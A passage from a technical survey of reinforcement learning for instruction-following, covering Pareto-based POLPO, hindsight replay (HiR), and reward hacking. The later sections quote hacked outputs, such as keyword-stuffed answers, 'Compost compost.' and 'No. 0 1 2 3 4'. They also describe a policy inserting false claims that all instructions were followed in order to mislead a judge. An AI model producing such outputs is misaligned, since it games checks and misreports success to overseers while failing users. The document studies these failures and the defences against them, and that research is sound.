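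*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale (2025)* uses the numbers in each constraint to catch contradictions that a simple conflict list would miss. If a prompt requires at least $N$ paragraphs, the program that builds it doesn't add a word limit below $10N$. *SEQUOR (2026)*, a benchmark for conversations, checks its sets of three constraints more thoroughly. Several judges must agree that a set is satisfiable in at least 70% of the tasks they consider, and models then attempt the tasks to see whether any response meets all three constraints.

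*CompoWorld* requires each task's checker to accept a reference solution, which tests the task and the checker together. The same test could help explain the 0% category in Zhang and colleagues' results. If the checker accepted a correct response written by hand, that would show that the constraint can be met, and the policy's failures would more likely come from the constraint's difficulty.

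## Learning from which constraints were met

The scarcity-aware reward changes each constraint's weight but still adds the verdicts into one number. In the composting group, B, C and D get the same number, although C meets only the opening-letter constraint and the other two meet only easier ones. Researchers have tried two ways of keeping the information about which constraints each response met. One compares two responses only when the verdicts show which is better, and the other rewrites the prompt to include only the constraints a response met.

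### Comparing responses without a total score

The comparison relies on Pareto dominance, a concept from economics. Response $i$ dominates response $j$ if it meets every constraint that $j$ meets and at least one more:

$$y_i \succ y_j \iff c_{i,k} \ge c_{j,k} \text{ for every } k, \text{ and } c_{i,k} > c_{j,k} \text{ for at least one } k .$$

Two responses are incomparable, meaning neither dominates the other, if each meets a constraint that the other fails. In the composting group, A dominates B because both meet the length and keyword constraints, but only A meets the bullet-point constraint. A also dominates D. B and D are incomparable. C is incomparable with A, B and D because it is the only response that meets constraint (d) and it fails every other constraint.

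No single reward can represent this pattern. If incomparable responses had equal rewards, A and B would both have the same reward as C, even though A is clearly better than B. If their rewards differ, the developer has in effect decided how many easy constraints one difficult constraint is worth.

### How POLPO learns from the comparisons

Yamashita and colleagues turned these comparisons into a training method called Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO). A partial order is a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. The method takes its scores from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

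1. Sample a response group, run the verifiers, and list every pair in which one response dominates the other.
2. Score each response by how much more probable the policy makes it than a fixed reference model, usually the model before training:

$$s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} .$$

3. Use the scores to give every possible ranking of the group a probability. The Plackett–Luce model fills the places from the top, each time choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$.
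4. Add up the probabilities of all the rankings that respect the comparisons from step 1.
5. Update the policy to increase the logarithm of that sum.

Yamashita and colleagues illustrate this with three programs and three tests. The verdicts are (1, 1, 0) for the first program, (0, 0, 1) for the second and (1, 0, 0) for the third. The first dominates the third, and the second is incomparable with both. Three of the six possible rankings put the first program above the third: 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. Suppose the current values of $e^{s_i}$ are 2, 1 and 1. The probabilities of the three rankings are then

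$$\frac{2}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{3} .$$

This equals $2/(2+1)$, the probability of choosing the first program over the third if they were the only two. The second program's score always cancels out, so the loss does not directly raise or lower it.

C is in the same position in the composting group. The rankings that count are those with A above both B and D, and C can be anywhere. Their total probability is

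$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_D}} ,$$

which is 1/3 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and all scores are 0. The table shows how strongly the first update would push each response. The two columns have different scales, so only the signs and the proportions within a column are comparable.

| Response | GRPO with pass-rate reward | POLPO |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.41 | +0.67 |
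| B | 0 | −0.33 |
| C | −1.41 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.33 |

POLPO thus no longer directly lowers the probability of C, the only response that meets constraint (d), but it doesn't raise it either. C's probability can still change because training on the other responses updates the same model.

A group of 16 responses has about 21 trillion possible rankings, too many to add up one by one. Many rankings have the same responses left to rank partway through, so the program only needs to process each subset of responses once, and 16 responses have 65,536 subsets. In the instruction-following experiments, the extra calculation took at most 0.12% of the time of a training update.

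### FizzBuzz with Pareto comparisons

The benefit was largest on the FizzBuzz task, which has 60 checks. POLPO reached a 90% probability of writing a correct program in all 15 runs, five for each of the three pairs of divisors, after about 96,000 to 100,000 sampled programs on average. The pass-rate reward had reached that level in only seven of the 15 runs, and the all-pass reward in none.

With the divisors 3 and 11, after 153,600 programs, the pass-rate policies still failed the check for 33 almost every time, while POLPO's policies passed it 99.28% of the time.

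Two incomplete programs show why a pass rate can mislead here. The first prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3 and "Buzz" for multiples of 11, and its third slot has no effect. It passes 59 of 60 checks, failing only the one for 33, where it prints "Fizz" instead of "FizzBuzz". The second program's first slot prints "FizzBuzz" for multiples of 33, its second prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, and its third also has no effect. It passes 56 checks, failing those for 11, 22, 44 and 55. The second program needs only one more correct slot, but the first needs changes to two because a program runs the first branch that applies. The pass-rate reward is still higher for the first. Neither program Pareto-dominates the other, and under that comparison training on the first does not have to discourage the second.

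The Pareto comparisons are only part of the explanation. Yamashita and colleagues also ran POLPO-Rate, which keeps POLPO's loss but ranks programs by pass rate. It reached the goal in 13 of the 15 runs, nearly twice as many as GRPO with the same ranking. POLPO-Rate needed more programs than POLPO for the first two pairs of divisors, and it failed in two runs with the divisors 3 and 11.

### Results on language tasks

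POLPO's closest competitors use the same Pareto comparisons with simpler losses. DPO-Pareto applies the DPO loss to each dominance pair separately and averages the results. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraphDPO, which compares each response with all the responses ranked below it at once.

In the composting group, GraphDPO's loss has the same form as POLPO's because only A dominates anything. The losses differ when several responses dominate the same others. If the group had a second response with the same verdicts as A, POLPO would require both to rank above B and D, which has probability 1/6 when all scores are equal. GraphDPO would compare each of the two with B and D separately, with probability 1/3 each, or 1/9 together.

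In their experiments, Liu and colleagues sorted responses into tiers and put programs with equal pass rates in the same tier, even if they passed different tests. C would still come last under that rule. For their comparison, Yamashita and colleagues used GraphDPO with the Pareto relation instead. The table shows the percentage of prompts with full success, with standard deviations over three training runs where available.

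| Test | GraphDPO | DPO-Pareto | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFM5 | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 61.3 ± 0.2 |
| MulDimIF | 89.7 ± 0.8 | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 90.1 ± 0.7 |
| MathIF, thinking enabled | 24.8 | 31.9 | 33.8 |
| MBPP, 4B | 65.87 ± 0.99 | 66.27 ± 0.76 | 67.93 ± 0.83 |
| MBPP, 0.6B | 41.27 ± 1.42 | 39.73 ± 2.30 | 44.73 ± 0.61 |

POLPO has the highest average in every row, but on the two instruction-following sets it leads the next-best method by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Its lead over GRPO with the pass-rate reward is clearer on IFM5 (4.2 points) than on MulDimIF (1.0 point).

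Pareto comparisons probably don't account for most of the gain on IFM5. Before training, 47.7% of its groups contained a dominance pair. In about four fifths of those groups, the distinct verdict vectors formed a single chain, each dominating the next, so ranking them by pass rate gives the same order. Only 8.9% of all groups contained both a dominance pair and incomparable responses. On MulDimIF that share was 31.2%, but the gain was smaller. Scores there were near 90%, which also left less room for improvement.

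Running POLPO-Rate on IFM5 would help separate the effects, but Yamashita and colleagues tested it only on FizzBuzz and MBPP. On MBPP, POLPO-Rate scored 42.0% with the smaller model and 67.4% with the larger one, compared with 44.7% and 67.9% for POLPO. These results favour Pareto dominance but are not conclusive, because POLPO-Rate's scores had a spread of about two points and it used the learning rate chosen for POLPO.

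Yamashita and colleagues also tried the reverse combination, using GRPO's update with the push that POLPO gives each response at equal scores. This did worse than either GRPO baseline on MBPP, and they conclude that the gain needs both the Pareto comparisons and POLPO's loss. But $\beta$ was only 0.001 in these experiments, so a response's log-probability would have to rise by almost 700 to double its weight $e^{s_i}$. The scores therefore probably stayed nearly equal throughout and POLPO's pushes hardly changed. The difference may instead come from other features of the update. GRPO averages over a response's tokens while POLPO adds them up, GRPO limits the size of each change, and in this test it ran at a lower learning rate that had not been chosen for it.

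### When no response dominates another

POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no response dominates another. Yamashita and colleagues name this as its main limitation. If the composting group consisted only of A and C, the pass-rate reward would favour A, but POLPO would make no update. Such groups were rare in their instruction-following data, where at most 1.3% of groups had differing verdicts but no dominance pair, whether the responses came from the untrained policy or the POLPO-trained one.

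Those prompts had at most eight constraints, and dominance becomes rarer as the number grows. If a policy meets each of $K$ constraints half the time, independently, the probability that one of two responses dominates the other is

$$2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^K - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K\right] .$$

If each response passes each constraint independently half the time, the chance that one of two responses dominates the other is about 51% with four constraints, 5% with 13 and 0.4% with 22. A group of 16 has 120 pairs, so we would expect five or six dominance pairs with 13 constraints but fewer than one with 22. Real verdicts are less independent. For example, the 60 FizzBuzz checks all test the same short program, and dominance was common enough there for POLPO to learn quickly. A prompt with 22 unrelated requirements would be a harder test.

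### Changing the prompt to fit the response

C is a poor answer to the composting prompt but a perfect answer to a shorter prompt whose only requirement is different opening letters. Hindsight methods use this by changing the prompt after the policy has responded.

An early version, *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), builds pairs for DPO by reversing the constraints that a response failed. To prefer A over C, it would keep the first three constraints and change (d) to require at least two sentences that start with the same letter, so that A meets all four constraints and C meets none. Reversing the first three constraints instead gives a pair that prefers C, which then meets all four while A meets none. The rejected response in each pair meets none of the constraints, so training does not wrongly discourage meeting any of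 them.

With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows standing instructions through a conversation, from 62.5 with ordinary DPO to 67.1. The average on Multi-IF rose from 66.7 to 69.2. Huang and colleagues argue that learning a constraint is not fundamentally different from learning its opposite. This is plausible for a word limit but less convincing for constraint (d), because almost any careless response meets the opposite constraint, and practising that teaches a model little about varying its openings.

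### How HiR replays failures

Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR) deletes the failed constraints instead of reversing them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, adapted it from Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method that lets an agent learn from a missed goal by treating the state it reached as the goal.

1. Sample six responses to a prompt and give each the all-pass reward.
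2. Choose two of the failed responses to replay.
3. For each of the two, write a new prompt that contains the original task and only the constraints the response met.
4. Give the response a reward of 1 under its new prompt.
5. Update the policy on all eight examples, the six original ones and the two replays.

If HiR chose A and C from the composting group, it would pair A with a prompt that leaves out the opening-letter constraint, and C with a prompt that keeps only that constraint. Each would earn 1 under its new prompt and still earn 0 under the original.

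HiR standardises rewards across the whole batch of prompts, so these zeros also affect the advantages. If all six responses to every prompt failed, a quarter of the rewards in the batch would be 1, giving each replay an advantage of +1.73 and each original example −0.58. The update would therefore make C more likely after the short prompt and less likely after the full one. Zhang and colleagues describe this as learning a preference between prompts in addition to the usual preference between responses. The contrast provides information about which constraints the response missed, which a reward of 0 alone does not.

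This helps with the full prompt if the policy learns from C how to vary sentence openings and can do so when other constraints are present. The policy gains nothing for longer prompts if it learns only to give responses like C to short prompts with one constraint. HiR also never provides a response that meets both the constraints C met and those A met, so the policy still has to find one itself.

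The choice in step 2 depends on two quantities. The first is the response's entropy, which is the policy's uncertainty about each token, summed over the response. The second is the fraction of constraints met, multiplied by a weight that starts at 2 and grows by 5% with each training step. HiR therefore replays varied responses early in training and later prefers those that nearly succeeded.

As written, this formula shifts sharply from rewarding mostly entropy to rewarding mostly met constraints. At the start, a response of 150 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 has a total entropy of 75, while the fraction of constraints met can add at most 2. After 100 steps, the weight on that fraction has risen to about 263, so meeting one more constraint out of four adds about 66. Longer responses also have more total entropy simply because they have more tokens. Among the starting weights that Zhang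 and colleagues tried, 2 worked best for all their models, and results fell noticeably only when the weight was very small or very large.

### What HiR achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 prompts, each with at least five constraints. Code checked about 62% of the constraints and DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the rest. The GRPO-style safeguard against large changes discards more tokens from replays, because it compares a token's probability under the new prompt with its old probability under the original prompt. HiR still learned faster than training with the pass-rate reward. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose response met every constraint.

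| Test | Llama-3.2-3B, pass-rate | Llama-3.2-3B, HiR | Qwen2.5-7B, pass-rate | Qwen2.5-7B, HiR | Qwen3-4B, pass-rate | Qwen3-4B, HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 79.1 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| IFBench | 26.6 | 30.4 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 36.9 | 40.5 |
| CFBench | 38.9 | 41.8 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 73.2 |
| InfoBench | 46.2 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| ComplexBench | 30.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
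| MulDimIF | 77.6 | 84.9 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| FollowBench | 61.1 | 63.6 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 78.2 | 80.4 |

HiR scored higher than the pass-rate reward in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points for the first two models and 2.4 for Qwen3-4B. It also beat the all-pass reward in every comparison. HiR didn't sample more responses than the pass-rate runs, which sampled eight per prompt, while HiR used six new responses and two replays. Each score is an average over five evaluations of one trained model, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. On three tests of mathematics and general knowledge, HiR changed scores by between −2.4 and +2.8 points.

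Replaying randomly chosen responses also beat the pass-rate reward, by an average of 1.4 to 2.6 points depending on the model, and HiR's selection rule added another 1.0 to 1.8 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the rewritten prompts, and a developer could start with random selection, which is simpler.

HiR looked less impressive when Wen and colleagues compared complete training methods for ScopeIF. The table shows the average over their four benchmarks.

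| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| MulDimIF | 43.6 | 43.1 |
| VerIF | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| HiR | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| ScopeIF | 52.8 | 55.2 |

HiR was 1.8 points behind VerIF with the smaller model and level with it on the larger one, even though VerIF's reward can take only three values. HiR was slightly ahead of VerIF on IFEval for both models, but behind it on IFBench. Each method used its own training data, and only ScopeIF's was built around constraints on parts of a response, which three of the four benchmarks emphasise. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of hindsight rewriting from the effect of HiR's training prompts. A fairer test would apply HiR to ScopeIF's prompts, with the same verifier and the same number of sampled responses.

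## Meeting the constraints while failing the task

Most of the rewards described so far depend only on whether a response meets its constraints. A short program can count bullet points, but it can't check whether they explain composting. Suppose a response to the composting prompt consists of the sentence "Compost compost." and three bullet points, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe". It is far below 120 words, uses the keyword twice, has exactly three bullet points and starts every sentence with a different letter. It therefore earns 1 under both the all-pass and the pass-rate reward, although a new gardener would learn nothing from it. A policy that learns to write such responses is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the developer meant to reward.

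### The flower-shop problem

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a policy that had over-optimised for constraints. The prompt is a word problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more pots a day for every yuan it takes off the price. The task is to find the price cut that gives the highest daily profit, and the amount of that profit. The response must also use the word "interview" at least five times, include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", have at least 972 words, and highlight at least six passages. The policy repeated the five keywords over and over in bold type.

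The problem itself is not difficult. With a price cut of $x$ yuan, the daily profit is

$$(40-x)(20+25x),$$

which is highest at $x = 19.6$, where it reaches 10,404 yuan. This takes a few lines, and the policy could have met the constraints in the remaining 900 or so words. But the checkers give no credit for the calculation, and a long list of keywords is a safe way to pass all of them.

### The cost in response quality

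Training on constraints also made the policy worse at ordinary requests. Pyatkin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, before this training and 21.3 after it. Its scores fell much less on school mathematics (GSM8K), from 84.3 to 83.2, and on general knowledge (MMLU), from 68.7 to 66.4. The policy apparently retained most of its knowledge but wrote worse answers.

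GPT-4.1 also rated responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, with the constraints removed from the prompts it was shown. It rated the trained model's responses lower than the starting model's on both tests. This is weaker evidence of hacking than the AlpacaEval result, because a judge that isn't shown a constraint may mark down a response for obeying it.

The same pattern appears in much newer models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models' answers to IFBench requests with and without the constraints. For example, when DeepSeek V4 Pro saw only the request, it gave a full explanation, which three judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When also told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check but scored 2.00. Models that met more constraints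 tended to give worse answers, and the quality of their answers fell most when the constraints were added. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that training on constraints caused the difference.

Yoon and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence of the cause. They used the pass-rate reward on prompts with one to five constraints to train Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking, and Tülu 3. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in all five settings.

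### Adding a preference reward

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the reward according to a preference model's score. If $V$ is a response's constraint reward and $S$ its preference score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

They chose the threshold of 7 because it was around the preference model's average score.

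| Tülu 3 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on constraints | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the model kept less than a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The reward may not explain the whole difference, since the combined run sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of 16 and its scores come from step 1,100.

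The condition $V > 0$ is meant to give the bonus only to responses that follow the constraints, but with partial credit, a response that meets only one of five constraints can qualify. The table shows the final reward when $V$ is the number of constraints met (IF-RLVR's sum with all weights equal to 1), the pass rate, or the all-pass reward.

| Response | $V$ is the number met | $V$ is the pass rate | $V$ is all-pass |
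|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint met, high preference score | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Two met, low preference score | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Three met, high preference score | 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| All five met, low preference score | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five met, high preference score | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The flower-shop prompt has four constraints. If $V$ is the number met, the list of keywords would earn 3.5 even with a low preference score, more than the 3 points for a good answer that misses two constraints. If $V is the pass rate, the preference model has too much influence. In the table, a response with a high preference score that meets one constraint earns more than twice as much as a low-scoring response that meets all five, and a low-scoring response that meets two earns less than a response that meets none. The all-pass reward gives the bonus only to responses that meet every constraint, but a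 good answer that misses one then earns less than a list of keywords.

### Checking whether a response fits the request

Yoon and colleagues avoid the extra preference model. Their method, CALIF, uses the frozen reference copy of the policy that many training runs already keep. It starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a response $y$ to a request $x$ with constraints $c$ as

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

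The verifiers approximate the first factor, whether the response meets the constraints. A constraint reward omits the second factor, which is how plausible the response would be as an answer to the request alone. Yoon and colleagues estimate this plausibility by $\ell$, the average log-probability per token that the reference model assigns to the response given only the request.

Simply rewarding a high $\ell$ led to another kind of hacking. The policy repeated phrases, because repeated text is easy to predict. CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper limit for each prompt before training. The reference model writes one response with the constraints and one without them, and their values of $\ell$ become the limits $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. If $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, the reward is

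$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{rate}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0, \\ r_{\text{rate}} + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{rate}} > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } r_{\text{rate}} = 0 \text{ or } \ell > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

A response that meets only one constraint can also get this bonus, but it does less harm than the preference bonus. With at most five constraints, each is worth at least 0.2, so a bonus of 0.1 can't outweigh meeting one more. The upper limit is riskier because it comes from a single sampled response, and a good answer that is more predictable than that sample earns nothing.

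In the same five settings, CALIF raised full compliance on IFBench from 27.0% to 34.6%. This was less than half the gain from the pass-rate reward alone, but the quality rating stayed at about its starting level (4.59). On three benchmarks with judged criteria, which code can't check, models trained with CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with the pass-rate reward did so in only 14.

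### IFDecorator's intent check and trap prompts

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to test directly whether a response does what the user wanted. Its three parts produce the training prompts, change the reward and measure hacking.

1. **Harder prompts with matching checks.** A program adds constraints to existing prompts and updates the checks to match. Qwen2.5-32B then writes eight responses to each prompt. The program keeps the prompt if at least one response passes but no more than half do, and otherwise revises it. This also removes many contradictory prompts. After five rounds and further filtering, about 21,000 prompts yielded 3,625 for training.
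2. **An intent check.** A judge decides whether the response fulfils the purpose of the prompt. Its verdict multiplies the all-pass reward, so a response earns 1 only if it meets every constraint and also does the task:

$$r = c_{\text{intent}} \prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k .$$

3. **Trap prompts.** These prompts invite known shortcuts, and a program looks for the shortcuts in the responses. For example, a prompt may ask for a title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and the program checks whether the response just copies "<<title>>". Other patterns are dummy list entries, trivial repetition such as "p p p", and copied section markers. The hacking rate is the share of trap prompts whose response matches at least one pattern.

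The trap prompts never affect the reward. If they did, the policy could learn to avoid the listed patterns while finding other shortcuts, and the hacking rate would no longer be a useful warning.

Without the intent check, training produced some responses that met the constraints but failed the task. In one example, the policy had to say whether a review of a closed restaurant was positive or negative and explain why, using capital letters, at least two italic passages and few uses of the letter "y". It replied "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY".

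The table gives the hacking rates and the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint met.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Hacking before | Hacking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 83.7% | 25.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no intent check | 72.6% | 90.0% | 25.6% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 80.2% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 85.4% | 31.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.5% | 87.4% | 14.5% | 7.6% |

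Guo and colleagues credit the intent check with cutting hacking from 14.53% to 7.60%. Those figures match the 32-billion-parameter model before and after all of its training, so they don't isolate the effect of the check. The two Qwen2.5-7B runs do, and the difference is larger, with hacking at 27.6% without the check and 5.5% with it. The run without the check also scored 6.3 points higher on IFEval, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the model that hacks more.

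Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B already matched a shortcut pattern on a quarter of the trap prompts, so the hacking rate also includes ordinary carelessness. Training with code as the only checker, with neither judged constraints nor an intent check, raised the rate to a peak of 65.7%. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent hacking. For the intent check, a 7-billion-parameter judge worked nearly as well as the 32-billion-parameter one. The rates cover only the patterns that the researchers listed in advance, so a new shortcut would not be counted as hacking.

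### Responses that mislead the judge

A judge brings its own weaknesses. Early in their training runs, He and colleagues found that the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into passing responses that had failed. Besides fine-tuning the judge on expert verdicts, they added two criteria to every prompt:

- The response is clean, without artifacts such as long self-evaluations.
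- The response is complete, so its last sentence is not cut off.

He and colleagues use the all-pass reward, so a response that fails either criterion gets no reward. Under a pass-rate reward, the same failure would lower the reward much less. If a prompt had seven criteria of its own, for a total of nine, a false claim of success would lower the reward by only one ninth. The policy would still gain reward overall if the claim led the judge to pass two criteria that the response had failed.

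Two examples show the effect of these measures. One prompt asked for a dragon-themed birthday invitation with only five exclamation points. A policy trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, miscounted its exclamation points, and then rewrote it several times until it ran out of space. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge also used too many exclamation points, but it wrote one invitation and stopped. Another prompt, from a teacher, asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the two extra criteria, the policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met and later repeated the whole set, whereas with them it wrote only the five jokes.

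He et al. write that the extra criteria fully addressed the problem in their experiments, but they don't report how often hacking occurred, and they expect new exploits to emerge. Their claim has some indirect support. They scored the final model with a different judge from the one used in training, and its win rate on Arena Hard, a test of open-ended chat, rose from 84.8% to 88.8%. The Tülu 3 model's score on AlpacaEval, by contrast, fell. One possible reason for the difference is that judged criteria cover more of the task than word counts do.

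Other projects have tried to make judges harder to mislead. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes the same false claims of success and regrades suspicious responses with a stricter prompt, which requires the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passes. The response loses credit for a criterion if the quotation is missing or is only a heading. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the policy never optimises the same list twice. This can't help against a response like "Compost compost.", because it passes every subset of the code-checked constraints.

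### When the constraint and the task really conflict

Sometimes an answer is worse because the constraint conflicts with the task, rather than because the policy is hacking the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. A recipe without a second "the" or "add" is bound to be awkward, so the policy has to give up some clarity or break the constraint. They found that many models prioritise the recipe, while models trained on constraints tend to prioritise the constraint. Either choice could be reasonable, depending on why the user asked.

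To tell the two cases apart, we can ask whether some response would meet the constraints and also do the task well. Such a response clearly exists for the flower-shop problem, so the list of keywords is exploitation. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply is also exploitation, because a proper explanation can easily contain five numbers. Few responses, if any, could do both for the tiramisu recipe, so the constraint itself causes some loss of quality. Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint.

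Constraints can also make a task harder without ruling out a good answer. In *SciMIF* (2026), a test made up of scientific questions, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 were generally more accurate when the prompts had no added constraints. The models may have made more mistakes with constraints because they had to meet more requirements at once.

Yoon and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much of the quality lost in training was avoidable. On prompts where the starting model had failed the check and the trained model passed it, quality fell by 2.05 points with the pass-rate reward and by 0.28 with CALIF. If the constraints had forced the loss, the two figures should be similar. But CALIF's policies passed fewer prompts, and the constraints in those prompts may have been easier to combine with a good answer, which could explain part of the difference.

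### Whether partial credit makes hacking easier

Policies have hacked both the pass-rate reward (Yoon and colleagues) and the all-pass reward (IFDecorator; He and colleagues). Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning, which applied the all-pass reward to constraints. In every pair, the later model met more constraints but gave worse answers, although its training also included other tasks.

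There is little reason to expect partial credit to matter when an empty response passes every check. Suppose a real answer meets each of four constraints 80% of the time and an empty one does so 95% of the time, independently. The pass-rate reward then averages 0.80 for real answers and 0.95 for empty ones, and the all-pass reward averages 0.41 and 0.81. The gap is wider under the all-pass reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which nearly cancels this difference between the rewards. In a large group with equal numbers of both responses, the average advantage of the empty ones exceeds that of the real ones by 0.84 under the pass-rate reward and 0.83 under the all-pass reward.

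This changes if one constraint requires real content. Suppose the prompt also asks for the reason to turn the compost heap, and the real answer includes it 80% of the time while the empty response never does. The all-pass reward then averages 0.33 for the real answer and 0 for the empty one. The pass-rate reward averages 0.80 and 0.76, so the policy gains only 0.04 by doing the task. This is a strong argument for multiplying an intent check into the reward, as IFDecorator does, instead of averaging it with the other verdicts.

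The best experimental evidence comes from medical advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of judged criteria raised its score on that kind of criterion from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case. Under the weighted sum, the model could make up for missing the key decision by adding easy advice.

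Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only for meeting a whole group recovered about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter didn't help. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3, which suggests why grouping works. Partial credit thus made this kind of hacking easier. However, the full method, which also rewrites the groups and adds conditions that void them, still left the physicians' score at 36.8, well below the untrained model's.

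Code-checked constraints may behave differently, because a response can often meet all of them without any useful content. There are some hints that partial credit matters there too, such as the programs that printed "0" to collect a bonus in *Agnostics*, and the MathIF policy that met more constraints but solved fewer problems when thinking was disabled. He and colleagues compared the two rewards but measured compliance, not hacking. None of these studies trained the same policy on code-checked constraints with each reward and compared the hacking rates. IFDecorator's trap prompts would make that experiment fairly simple if the developer turned off the intent check in both runs.

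## Whether training carries over to new constraints

A developer can write checkers for a few dozen kinds of constraint, but users will think of many more. A policy trained on word limits, keywords and bullet points may never have encountered anything like constraint (d), which requires a different opening letter in every sentence. It may still meet this constraint if it learned to compare its own text with whatever the prompt requires, but probably won't if it learned only to handle familiar templates. To find out, researchers need to test it on constraints that are absent from the training data.

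### IFBench and IFTrain

IFBench contains 58 constraints that are not in IFEval, in seven categories such as counting, ratios and copying. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote some of them and collected others from people who use language models. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The researchers added one or two constraints to each of 300 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and annotators checked that the constraints suited the requests.

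Training used IFEval's 25 constraints and 29 further ones, called IFTrain, written for that purpose. Most IF-RLVR runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts with up to six constraints each.

The Tülu 3 model that reached 92.2 on IFEval gained at least 19 points on IFBench. Accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on IFBench's word constraints, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting. The model's overall IFBench score is 45.9 in the paper's introduction but 44.6 in its tables. The higher figure may be a slip, because the tables give 45.9 for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

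Some of the test constraints closely resemble the training ones. Both lists require a given keyword to be the $m$-th word of the $n$-th sentence. The palindrome constraint requires one palindrome in IFTrain and at least ten in IFBench. The copying constraint requires the policy to copy the text between two character positions in IFTrain and between two word positions in IFBench. The gain is therefore good evidence that training carries over to similar constraints, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. The same applies to the scarcity-aware reward, whose nine-point gain on IFBench also came from training on IFTrain.

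### Varying the training constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues changed one feature of the training set at a time, starting from the Tülu 3 checkpoint.

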